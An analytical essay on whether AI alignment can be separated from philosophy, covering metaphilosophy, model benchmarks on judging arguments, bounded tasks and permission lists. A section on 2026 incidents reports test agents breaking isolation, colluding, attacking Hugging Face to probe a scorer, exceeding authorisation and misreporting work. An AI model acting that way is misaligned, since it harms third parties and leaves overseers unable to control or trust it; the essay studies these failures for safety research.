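One reader replied that uncertainty about the nature of values needn't make anyone uncertain about which values to hold. This is often true of people. A mother can be unsure whether moral realism is correct without wondering whether to feed her children, because almost every moral theory implies that she should. The reply is weaker when the right action depends on which theory is correct. Suppose Ana asks an AI to plan an enormous dairy farm. If a cow's suffering objectively matters as much as a person's, the AI should perhaps refuse, but if morality depends on what people value on reflection, the AI has to work out what Ana or humanity would conclude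 about cows.

Another suggestion was to divide the work between several systems. One would do philosophy without considering itself an agent with a stake in the answer, another would plan on behalf of people, and simple tools would follow instructions. This addresses the fifth step, because the system that discovers a reason to doubt human values would have no plans of its own to change. It doesn't fully address the sixth, because training the philosophical system to reach conclusions its developers find acceptable could distort its reasoning even if it never acts on its conclusions. The reader who suggested the division was unsure whether some version of the conflict would remain.

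A third reader cared less whether the first powerful AIs were aligned than whether they took control or did something irreversible. He imagined growing up in a society that considered slavery natural, and concluded that an AI trained to repeat its makers' opinions would be a bad outcome. If an AI refused a request because it might be morally wrong, he would count that as a great success, provided the AI didn't seize power. This seems the best of the three replies. On this view, a philosophically competent AI will have doubts, and safety depends on what it does about them. Developers would then have to train an AI not to gather power without also training away its doubts, and nobody has shown that they can do this.

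### Grading a philosopher

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* claims that anyone who takes a moral problem to a leading model is almost certain to get a more sophisticated and sensible answer than most humans would give. That may well be true, but doing better than most humans is a low standard for alignment research, since most humans would be poor at it. Sounding like a philosopher is an even lower standard. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey of how researchers use language models, mentions studies suggesting that even GPT-3 could write texts comparable to those of professional philosophers such as Daniel Dennett.

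*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) provides a more demanding test. It contains 951 critiques of short arguments about ethics, decision theory, AI safety, politics and other subjects. Experts rated each critique on how central its target was to the argument, how successfully it attacked that target, whether its claims were correct, and how clear it was. They also gave each critique an overall score from 0 to 1. When experts disagreed strongly, they discussed the case and could add a revised rating.

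One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only describes what she believes. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts gave that critique between 0.95 and 1.

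Cooper and colleagues then compared how models and their main rater ranked critiques of the same argument. When a model put two critiques in the wrong order, its penalty was the difference between the human scores for the two. GPT-5 did best, with an average penalty of 0.080, against 0.173 for random ratings. More capable models generally did better, but letting a model reason for longer made little difference. It reduced the penalty from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 and increased it from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

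They had also worried that safety training might make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. Newer and larger models generally did better, which is weak evidence against Wei Dai's sixth step. The evidence is weak because the test compared different models rather than versions of the same model with and without alignment training, and because his argument is mainly about what an AI concludes about its own values.

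The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are better at judging such arguments. But one person supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings. A model could also do fairly well by recognising the style, because critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, while long ones by the researchers themselves were almost always strong. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) found only moderate agreement with people on arguments in general. The best of its 12 freely available models had a correlation of about 0.47 with human rankings.

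Judging other people's arguments is also easier than producing a good new one. The *AI Philosophy Competition*, which closes on 31 October 2026, invites original essays written mainly by AI, each with a report on how the entrant produced it. A committee of philosophers including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge them. The verdicts will be useful evidence about the best essays people can get from a model, but less informative about the model's reliability, because entrants can generate hundreds of essays and submit the best three.

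### Training a skill without an answer key

The argument for a theory of consciousness is most of what people have to go on, so if an AI produced the theory, it matters a great deal whether the AI reasoned well. Doctors can test a cure for cancer by giving it to patients and seeing whether they recover. This difference weakens a comparison with medicine that philosophers who favour using AI in their research often make, according to Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog. They say that if a machine found a cure for cancer, nobody would care how it did so.

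The lack of a test also makes the skill hard to train. If human judges reward the essays they find most convincing, the model learns to convince those judges. The judges may also disagree about what good philosophy is. One of Wei Dai's readers pointed out that a phenomenologist, who studies the structure of experience, might think a clear answer about evidence and logic was too bad to count as philosophy, and an analytic philosopher might think the same of the phenomenologist's answer.

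Cooper and colleagues propose rewarding good judgement of arguments instead of correct conclusions. People who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that an objection to it is relevant or that it misses the point. This is a sensible start, and the experts' agreement about Aunt Dahlia supports it. But a philosopher also has to weigh many decent arguments against each other, and somebody who rates each one correctly could still reach the wrong conclusion, as could somebody combining ten papers that share an assumption.

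Bowkis and colleagues discuss two other approaches. The first is to train a model on a similar task that people can grade, and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, a model that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also become good at designing new ones. But to check whether it had, people would need to judge the new tests, which is the skill they lacked. The second is to break a hard question into easier ones, perhaps by having two AIs debate until they reach a single point that a person can decide. Some of those smaller questions would still require difficult judgements, and there is currently no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

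Researchers can test such methods on questions that experts can answer and other people can't. If non-experts with AI help reach the experts' answers, the method works for that kind of question. Researchers can't run this test on questions that experts can't answer either.

It might be wiser to give AI systems a smaller role. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be: To orient ourselves in thinking* suggests that, in the near term, AI will mostly help philosophy by organising large amounts of human thought, not by reasoning independently. If an AI system maps every published objection to a theory, people can check the map against the original texts and judge the theory themselves. But progress would still be limited by how fast human philosophers work, which is a serious drawback if AI companies won't wait for them.

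### Problems that decision-makers don't see

Companies may not wait for a problem to be solved if nobody in charge knows about it. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow a release while it remains open. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders and policymakers may well allow a release despite it. For example, a model that helps people build weapons is a legible problem, while one that gives slightly too much weight to one type of moral argument is probably illegible.

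He concludes that work on legible problems can do harm. Suppose a company will release a powerful model as soon as it has solved the legible problems, the ones it can see. If those take three years and the illegible ones take five, the company releases the model two years too early. If extra researchers solve the legible problems in two years, it releases the model three years too early. By this reasoning, explaining an illegible problem to the people in charge is almost as good as solving it.

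Automated research could widen the gap. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study were good at reducing failures that already had a benchmark, and most legible problems either have one or could soon get one. If machines speed up this work much more than they speed up philosophy, a company will run out of visible reasons to wait sooner.

The argument depends on leaders holding back a release until the problems they can see are solved. One reader doubted that they would, and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". So some customers tolerate some visible problems, but a problem that looked likely to kill people might still stop a release. Wei Dai also mentions Christiano's counterargument that researchers sometimes have to solve a legible problem first to learn how to solve a less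 legible one. That is a good reason to keep working on current models, but only if the lessons carry over. Another reader thought that they often don't, and that popular fixes such as training models on human ratings make the hidden problems worse.

The same sceptical reader thought that most of the philosophical problems could wait until after people had built a very capable AI, provided it was corrigible. But he also saw a risk in this approach, because even if philosophers found the right answers and put them into the AI, public pressure could force its owners to change them to wrong ones.

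In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Wei Dai hopes that future AI advisers will understand the illegible problems even if today's leaders never do. Many of these problems are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy, and he considers the need for that skill an illegible problem too. He has also warned that partial improvement could be dangerous, because hardly anyone trusts an AI that is obviously bad at philosophy, but many people might rely on one that seems good at it before it actually is.

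## Bounded tasks and staying within permission

People don't need to trust an AI's philosophical reasoning if its task doesn't require any. Developers could start with such tasks, if any useful ones exist. The labels "values-complete" and "metaphilosophy-complete" would also mean very little if they covered every problem in AI safety. Three of the best candidates for exceptions are proving theorems, copying a strawberry, and using only the systems and actions that an owner has authorised.

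### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A program called a proof checker then confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An AI can find the proof in any way it likes, because the checker examines only the finished product. The specification of the task has four parts:

1. the axioms and the rules of inference
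2. the statement to prove
3. a program that accepts or rejects each attempt
4. limits on the time, computers and electricity the AI may use

The first three parts don't refer to what people care about. A proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's values, so checking it is values-free. Checking it doesn't require philosophy either, because the checker only establishes that the theorem follows from the listed axioms. It doesn't have to settle whether those axioms are true, which philosophers of mathematics dispute in some cases.

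People can still ask for the wrong theorem. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof of Fermat's last theorem and asks the AI to prove that no whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The AI disproves this with a = 0 and b = c = 1, because she forgot to say that the numbers must be positive. The AI has missed what she meant, but she can correct the mistake by adding the word "positive", and the AI doesn't need to know anything else about her.

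The fourth part involves values. An AI that would do anything to find a proof might take over other people's computers to search faster. How much electricity it should use on a theorem depends on what else people want the electricity for, but the AI's owner can decide that herself and set a numerical limit. She also decides which theorems are worth proving. The AI then only has to respect her limits, which is the same problem as staying within permission.

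### Two strawberries on a plate

In Yudkowsky's strawberry test, an AI must put two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level, but not the molecular level, on a plate and then do nothing else. Nobody can currently copy a fruit cell by cell, so an AI that succeeds must be very capable. If it makes strawberries and not something else, its developers know how to give it a goal. If it then stops, they have also limited what it does to pursue that goal.

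The specification has to identify a strawberry inside the AI's model of the world. A picture isn't enough, because a plastic strawberry can look the same to a camera. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* considers the much simpler problem of finding gliders, which are small travelling patterns in Conway's Game of Life. It claims the same approach would apply just as well to finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum physics. This is a hard technical problem, but recognising a strawberry doesn't depend on how much you value strawberries.

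"Identical" could mean that every cell in one strawberry has a cell of the same type in the same position in the other, within some tolerance. That definition, the choice of plate and the deadline are also values-free.

The requirement to "do nothing else" is harder to meet. Taken literally, it is impossible, because the atoms have to come from somewhere and the work gives off heat. Critics of the test have also pointed out that an AI with human values would probably fail it, since passing would mean standing by while almost two people die every second. An AI that simply pursued those values would have more important things to do than copy fruit. The strict version of the test is therefore a poor candidate for values-completeness, because passing it requires more than a full account of human values.

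A more sensible version only forbids the AI to cause a catastrophe. Its designers could try to express this as physical limits: use at most 10 kilograms of material, stay inside one sealed laboratory, and finish within a month. But a few grams of an infectious microbe would satisfy the limit on material, and could kill millions of people if the seal failed. A designer who adds a rule against such microbes is relying on her knowledge that people want to stay alive. Impact measures are meant to avoid the need for a list of such rules, but it is hard for them to separate changes that matter to people, such as a broken vase, from changes that don't, such as shifted sand.

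However, the AI is allowed to leave the plate empty whenever it isn't sure that a plan is safe. Because it can refuse, it never has to rank two catastrophes, so the task is values-dependent but not values-complete. It can also be far more cautious than people would want, because nobody needs the strawberries. People could make part of the judgement themselves by inspecting the plan before the AI carries it out, although they may not understand a plan that relies on entirely new biology.

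### A list of permissions or a guess about objections

Suppose Ana runs an online shop and asks an AI agent to fix a fault in its website. She could allow the agent to read and change the website's code and run the result on a test server, and forbid everything else. Or she could tell it to do nothing she would object to.

| What the agent might do | Under the list | Under "nothing Ana would object to" |
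|---|---|---|
| Run the new code on the test server | allowed | allowed |
| Read a public manual on the web | forbidden | allowed |
| Delete the whole feature that contains the fault | allowed | forbidden |
| Open customers' records to reproduce the fault | forbidden | depends on Ana |
| Use a password that a colleague left in the code | forbidden | almost certainly forbidden |

A complete list has to name the systems, the actions, the rule for anything not mentioned, and the people who can grant further permission. It also has to cover indirect action. If the agent changes the code so that the live website sends it customers' records, the agent has obtained those records even though it only edited code. Recognizing this requires understanding cause and effect, but not what Ana cares about.

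Once the list exists, checking an action against it is values-free. Ana used her values to write it, and she made two mistakes. The list forbids a harmless manual, and it allows the agent to delete a feature her customers need. The broader instruction avoids both mistakes only if the agent can predict her reaction to anything it might do. An agent that always predicted correctly would know a lot about her values, though not all of them.

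Another big advantage of the list is that a separate program can enforce much of it by blocking access to everything that isn't on it. To enforce "nothing Ana would object to", the program would need a model of Ana.

The obvious drawback of a strict list is that the agent gives up more often. Suppose the repair is worth 10 to Ana but requires a step that isn't on the list. The step is harmless in 199 cases out of 200, and in the other she loses 5,000. Going ahead is worth 10 − 5,000/200 = −15 on average, and giving up is worth 0. The agent could also ask. If Ana loses 1 by answering and always recognises the harmful case, asking is worth 10 × 199/200 − 1 = 8.95. If the possible loss were only 1,000, going ahead would be worth 5, which is better than giving up but still worse than asking. So the agent doesn't need to know how bad the harm would be, as long as it knows that it lacks permission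 and Ana is there to answer.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a particular program through a particular weakness. The evaluation organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

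The instructions made clear that each agent should use only the specified weakness. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which left many agents with an impossible task. These agents looked for another way to get a passing score. The main motive for the attack was apparently to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and for about 60 it seemed to be the main reason. An AI model did this classification, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully.

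The agents' written reasoning suggests that they did not lack the relevant knowledge of human values. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Wijk and colleagues examined between 10 and 30 transcripts for this kind of awareness. They found that agents often described their actions as unintended, and found none that had concluded the attack was part of the task.

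A few agents held back. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but continued to use its stolen access. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. But of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. A scan of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

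This is strong evidence that the agents broke a simple rule they already knew. They didn't need a complete theory of what OpenAI's staff care about to follow it. However, the rule may not have made clear who could extend their permission. Agents received requests from one another and may have treated these as instructions, and according to one researcher, they had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Clarifying the rule wouldn't have required any information about values either.

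The evidence about motives is also limited. A model's written reasoning may not be what caused its behaviour. The investigators also relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the attacking agents were copies of that model. They noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out.

OpenAI later tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so 48% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

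However, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two results can both be correct, since the tests put the models in different situations. Together they suggest that a model trained to follow a rule reliably in one kind of situation may not do so in another.

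The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, had more obvious problems. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue without asking permission and use outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

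GPT-6.1 Astra was also less prone to "laziness" than earlier models, meaning that it gave up less easily when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. In Ana's case, the trade-off is between going ahead and giving up. An agent can often avoid it by asking, which GPT-6.1 Astra didn't do reliably.

We can learn less about values from this case than from the attack on Hugging Face. Users rarely write a complete list of permissions, so an agent often has to guess what they would allow. To judge whether a tool is unsafe, it also needs some idea of what could harm them. OpenAI's public statements don't distinguish broken rules from bad guesses about permission. But even the guesses seem to require only ordinary knowledge about users, and inaccurate reports about completed work are a failure of honesty.

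Mint reports that on 20 September a different model, an agent in training, broke an even simpler rule. It was meant to work offline but reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system sent an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls, monitoring and alignment training. The first three don't depend on an agent's willingness to obey. Developers can use them because "stay offline" is a rule that other software can check, although the September incident shows the checks can fail too.

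### The case for not modelling people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the field should put more effort into safe AI systems that work without human models, meaning learned models of what people value or approve of, or of how they think and behave.

Their main reason is that people need to be able to check a system's work independently. Suppose an AI designs a transport network for a new city. Half of its designs are good, and human reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved designs are good. But if the AI has learned what impresses reviewers, the reviewers might approve 80% of its bad designs. Only 53% of the approved designs would then be good, so approval would be almost useless as evidence of quality. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness, because it only tests whether each step of a proof is valid.

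Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. If developers keep rejecting designs that look bad and adjusting the system, they may end up with a system whose bad designs look good. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker than when the system itself works out how to win approval.

Programming errors could be more dangerous in a system that has an accurate model of human preferences. A mistake that reverses the goal of a puzzle-solving machine would only make it avoid solving puzzles, while the same mistake in a machine that models human preferences could make it pursue what people hate most. A good model of human psychology could also help a faulty system manipulate people, and an extortionist could coerce a system that cares about human values by threatening to harm people. Finally, a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be conscious and able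 to suffer.

The Hugging Face attack both supports and limits the argument about independent checks. The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts. They then put enormous effort into satisfying this imaginary scorer, which is what goes wrong when a system studies the test instead of the task. But they took the scorer to be a program, so they could have done much the same without a model of human psychology.

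Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim their case is decisive, and they give several reasons why human models are hard to avoid. A transport network is for people, so its designer has to know something about them. Even an abstract puzzle contains clues about whoever wrote it. Users also like to give vague instructions, and nobody knows how to turn these into precise tasks automatically without modelling what the users mean.

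Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Developers of general-purpose language models have done the opposite, so the advice is now more useful for specialised systems. They also thought that developers should either model people very well or not at all. Today's assistants do neither, since they know a great deal about people but don't reliably act on that knowledge.

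### Are bounded systems too weak?

A machine that proves any theorem, or assembles any object atom by atom, could be completely obedient and still not make the future much better. Kumar and Garrabrant raise this objection to their own proposal, and it also applies to restricted oracles. Even giving everyone access to the machine doesn't guarantee a good result.

The objection is more serious if other developers don't accept the same limits. Suppose one company builds only theorem provers and agents with short lists of permissions, while a competitor builds an agent that makes its own long-term plans and is far more capable than any human. The first company's caution doesn't protect anybody from the competitor's agent.

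*What is it to solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes avoiding the problem from solving it. People avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents and no AI takes over. They might still get most of the benefits of superintelligence from narrow systems, or from large numbers of fast agents that are only somewhat more capable than humans. But this is stable only if nobody later builds the more dangerous superintelligent agents. Otherwise, people have gained time but still have to learn how to handle such agents.

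The same essay points out that safe methods need only be competitive enough that nobody actually causes a takeover by building something less safe, so they don't have to match every conceivable rival. If only three companies can build a dangerous agent, and all three accept limits that inspectors can check, bounded systems may be enough for as long as the agreement lasts. Bounded systems probably won't be enough if thousands of groups can build such an agent. The number of groups and whether they keep their promises have little to do with how much of human values a machine can learn.

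Bounded systems could also make the world harder to attack. A theorem prover can help engineers prove that software meets a formal security requirement, which removes some of the weaknesses that a hostile AI might use. It wouldn't stop that AI from persuading an employee to give up a password. A system that shut down dangerous projects itself would be a nanny AI, and it would have to make all the value judgments that role requires.

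## Whether these problems can be separated from the rest

Bounded systems let people put off the hard philosophy, but companies are already building AI agents for open-ended work. Their developers would like to get an agent's motives right first and deal with philosophical questions separately. Whether they can do so depends partly on what "separately" means. A self-driving car's brakes and its map are separate in some ways but not in others:

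- *By definition.* A brake failure isn't a map error, even if both put the car in the same river.
- *In research.* One team can improve the brakes while another improves the map.
- *In time.* The company can sell the car with good brakes now and correct the map later, provided nobody drives into a river first.
- *In the finished system.* A car with good brakes and a bad map is safe only if it goes slowly enough to stop when the road ends.

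### Trying to do what somebody wants

In 2018, Christiano set out a narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what a person wants. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as he can but makes mistakes. The assistant might misread an instruction, fail to realise that a side effect is bad, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching the assistant more would make him better at his job but not more aligned, because this definition concerns only motives.

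"Trying to do what a person wants" has two readings, which philosophers call *de dicto* and *de re*. Suppose Ana wants oranges, but an AI buys her apples because it believes she wants those. The AI is aligned on the *de dicto* reading, since it is trying to get whatever Ana wants and is only mistaken about what that is. It isn't aligned on the *de re* reading, because Ana wants oranges and the AI isn't trying to get them.

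| What the AI does | Aims at whatever Ana wants (*de dicto*)? | Aims at the things Ana in fact wants (*de re*)? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys apples to please her, wrongly thinking she prefers them | yes | no |
| Buys oranges because oranges are its own fixed goal | no | yes, until her taste changes |
| Plans a dairy farm to please her, which she would regret on reflection | yes | no, if "wants" refers to her values on reflection |

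Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, on which a moral error is a different problem from misalignment. On the *de re* reading, an AI with open-ended tasks would be aligned only if it had identified everything people actually want, so alignment would be values-complete. Whether the problems are separate by definition therefore depends on the reading.

The *de dicto* reading still leaves one large philosophical question. An AI that aims at whatever Ana wants needs some idea of what it means for her to want something, and Christiano counts clarifying this as part of the alignment problem. A rough answer may be enough for an AI that shops for fruit.

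Christiano originally said he left moral errors out of the definition because they were much less urgent and fixing them would probably take totally different techniques. He later said in discussion that he shouldn't have put it that way, because a definition is a bad tool for deciding which research to prioritize. He still considered the problems conceptually different, and wanted people to work on them and compare their importance separately.

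Rohin Shah supported Christiano's definition because it usefully divides the work into motivation and competence. In ambitious value learning, by contrast, researchers first define the right behaviour and then try to get a machine to produce it. Shah thought most of the urgent difficulty was in motivation, since an AI that is trying to help is much less likely to cause human extinction by mistake.

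Wei Dai found the division useful but disagreed about urgency, because the competence half contains problems he considers crucial, such as helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. He also worried that people who hear that alignment is the most urgent problem might think "alignment" covers everything necessary for a good outcome, which is how he believed MIRI used the word.

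The distinction between motives and competence is sound, but it doesn't show that either problem can wait, because people can define almost any two problems separately.

### Five ways for things to go well

Wei Dai's case against waiting is *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. A good long-term future seems to require correct answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. Assuming that everything else about AI goes well, he originally saw three ways to get those answers, and other people later suggested two more:

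1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy and program that into the AI, which then solves philosophical problems by itself.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or consults simulated humans.
4. Everybody agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone colonises space. Humans, perhaps with help from AIs, then spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy.
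5. AIs are corrigible to their users, some of whom care about getting philosophy right. The AIs keep these users safe, and secure them a fair share of the universe, until somebody solves the problems. Enough users care for the future to be mostly good, and nobody's ignorance causes a disaster in the meantime.

Wei Dai expects all five options to run into trouble from competition, failures to coordinate and how easily people go wrong. If each option had an independent 20% chance of working, the chance of at least one working would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Adding a 50% chance of an obstacle that blocked every option would lower this to about 34%.

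One reader dismissed the list as an argument from lack of imagination, since there may be ways that nobody has thought of. Wei Dai answered that when people search for a plan for some time and find only difficult ones, this is evidence that the problem is hard. The reader accepted that, but said that Soviet physicists had rejected a whole approach to particle physics for years because of a mathematical inconsistency. He said the approach went on to produce quantum electrodynamics, the most precise theory in physics, though it is still inconsistent. Perhaps people could likewise make AI safe enough without finishing the philosophy.

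Another reader distinguished a pretty good future from the best possible one. If happy lives for humanity's descendants would be good enough, the argument shows that people risk losing a great deal of value without philosophical progress, not that they are doomed. Wei Dai agreed there was a significant chance of getting lucky in this way, but didn't want to rely on it. The distinction considerably weakens the argument for anyone who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe.

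A third reader was most optimistic about corrigible AI, and thought it might "just work" if enough overseers cared about philosophy. Wei Dai was less hopeful, because AI companies compete for customers, so customers who want to take risks will find an AI that lets them. If the AIs answer to the companies instead, that much power could corrupt the people who run the companies. And a cautious AI that asks its overseer about everything might corrupt the overseer's values with its questions.

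The reader thought these worries applied equally to the first three options. Wei Dai disagreed, because an AI with a correct method for philosophy could later undo the damage to people's values. The reader then suggested building a corrigible AI first and using it to work on metaphilosophy, which should be easier than working without one.

Whether this helps depends on how much AI speeds up philosophy compared with technology. The reader guessed that the gap between them might shrink, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and so have more room to improve, but called this guess "extremely fragile". Wei Dai expected the gap to grow, since the market pays more for technical skill. In Cooper and colleagues' results on rating arguments, newer models generally did better but longer reasoning hardly helped, which partly fits both views.

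Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic, partly because philosophy doesn't require laboratories, so AIs could plausibly do it quickly. In one scenario, upgraded versions of current models make competent philosophical decisions but still leave some questions unsolved and probably lose a lot of value.

### Getting people to wait

Shah agreed with Wei Dai that people will have to solve metaphilosophy eventually, but considered this mainly a problem of social coordination. He thought that if the people in charge of an AI agree that metaphilosophy matters, and the AI is trying to help them, they can deliberate for as long as they need without worrying about food, shelter or disease. He was very pessimistic about an AI taking up the problem if the people in charge of it don't agree that it matters. He therefore supported efforts to persuade people to deliberate before they colonise space.

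Wei Dai asked why the same reasoning didn't apply to narrow alignment. If people can coordinate to hold back until they have solved philosophy, they can presumably do the same with AI until they have solved alignment, and then alignment isn't urgent either. Shah replied that stopping something already under way is harder than agreeing on rules for something new. For example, someone who is about to get a hovercar might not mind a delay in going to Mars. Wei Dai then asked whether this would have been a good argument when AI itself was new. This question is difficult for Shah because people did not agree to hold back AI at that time.

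Shah also posed a dilemma for anyone who wants a technical solution. If the solution does what the AI's operator would want on reflection, an AI with the right motives would do it anyway. If it does something else, the operator has no reason to use it. But this overlooks the possibility that a well-motivated AI lacks the necessary skill. The operator would presumably want an AI that can tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, but an AI with excellent motives may not be able to, so somebody has to develop that ability.

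### A button that makes someone more powerful

Zhu argues that alignment can't be separated from what he calls *metaphilosophical competence*. He imagines a button that makes any person you name a quadrillion times more powerful, through some combination of faster thought, greater intelligence and more resources. He would be afraid to press it, even though everyone you could name has human values and almost all of them care about humanity's future.

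A person given great power might fall into an *epistemic pit*, a badly wrong conclusion that she abandons only after an extremely long time, or never. With so much power, she would have little reason to listen to people who disagreed with her. She might also do something irreversible, such as building a superintelligence without appreciating the risks. An AI with human values could make the same mistakes, so those values may not be enough to make it safe.

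Zhu uses "metaphilosophical competence" to mean roughly what would protect her from both failures, including rationality as well as skill in philosophy. He guessed that fewer than 100 living people, and perhaps none, would have more than a 50% chance of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe if he pressed the button for them. He held these views weakly.

One critic thought that more than 1% of people would use the power to let the world go on deliberating as it does now. That is around 80 million people, nearly a million times Zhu's estimate. The critic added that these people could make some easy improvements, such as preventing nuclear war. Zhu was more worried about people with an ideology. He thought that if any religious leader had this power, the whole world would probably stay religious forever. No experiment could settle which of them is closer to the truth.

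Another reader pointed out that the button mixes up bad values with bad reasoning. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips may reason perfectly well. Zhu replied that values often come from reasoning. A man who believes everyone is selfish may act selfishly, which leads others to treat him selfishly and confirms his belief. If he understood this, he might try being generous and stop being selfish. This is plausible for many people but less so for a machine with a fixed goal.

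Zhu also claims that the paperclip machine would need metaphilosophical competence before it built a more powerful successor, because the successor might make an irreversible mistake and ruin the plan. The claim supports Christiano's definition, since a skill that every agent needs, whatever its goals, is part of competence, not motives. But it also supports Zhu's warning about the finished system, because an AI with good motives and too little of this skill could lose everything its owner cares about.

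The size of the danger depends on how quickly the AI gains power. Zhu's button does everything in one step. Developers who extend an AI's powers gradually can look for mistakes at each stage and stop if they find one, although they will catch only the mistakes they can recognise.

### Arguments that could change an AI's goals

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider how a successfully aligned AI might later go wrong by encountering a philosophical argument that changes its goals.

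Suppose you learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. Your belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. An *evolutionary debunking argument* applies the same reasoning to moral beliefs. On this argument, they are unjustified because natural selection shaped them, and it favours beliefs that help creatures reproduce, whether or not those beliefs are true. Some versions apply to all moral beliefs, and others only to a few, such as the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

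Philosophers disagree about whether any of these arguments succeed. Dale and Saad argue that developers have to deal with them anyway under many approaches to alignment. An AI that aims at the moral truth has to consider them. An AI that aims at human preferences may have to as well, because people might want it to take account of where their values came from. And even a bad argument could lead an AI to change its goals.

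The simple remedies don't work well:

- *Hide the arguments.* The premises are scattered across an AI's training data, and removing them could damage its reasoning about other subjects. An AI that noticed the gap might infer that the arguments were good enough to be worth hiding.
- *Train it to accept them all.* It would quickly abandon the goals its developers gave it.
- *Train it to accept only some.* It might generalise badly. An AI that learns to reject favouritism towards humans, because this comes from tribal instincts, might also reject the belief that friends and family are important.

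An AI that aims at whatever its user wants has no obvious reason to care that evolution shaped the user's tastes, unless the user cares. But it could ask whether the origin of its own goals matters. Dale and Saad point out that it would know its goals were chosen by humans, who are often irrational. It might then doubt that it should do what the user wants. Training it not to have such doubts could distort its philosophical reasoning, as Wei Dai argues in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*.

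Dale and Saad would rather have an AI that changes its goals too little than too much, because responding incorrectly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly wouldn't make a dangerous one safe. They suggest training an AI to get human approval before any high-stakes action, which is a form of corrigibility. If this works, people don't have to decide whether the debunking arguments are correct before building the AI, which gives some support to leaving the philosophy for later.

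### Enough philosophy for the next step

Carlsmith thinks that AIs need to do some philosophy well, but that people don't need to solve philosophy first. He sees philosophy as a way to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people who broadly agree about right and wrong may not know what to conclude about medical experiments on pigs. There may be no single correct way to extend their moral practices to these experiments, but they may still want an AI to do so as they would on reflection. Carlsmith calls this *human-like philosophy*.

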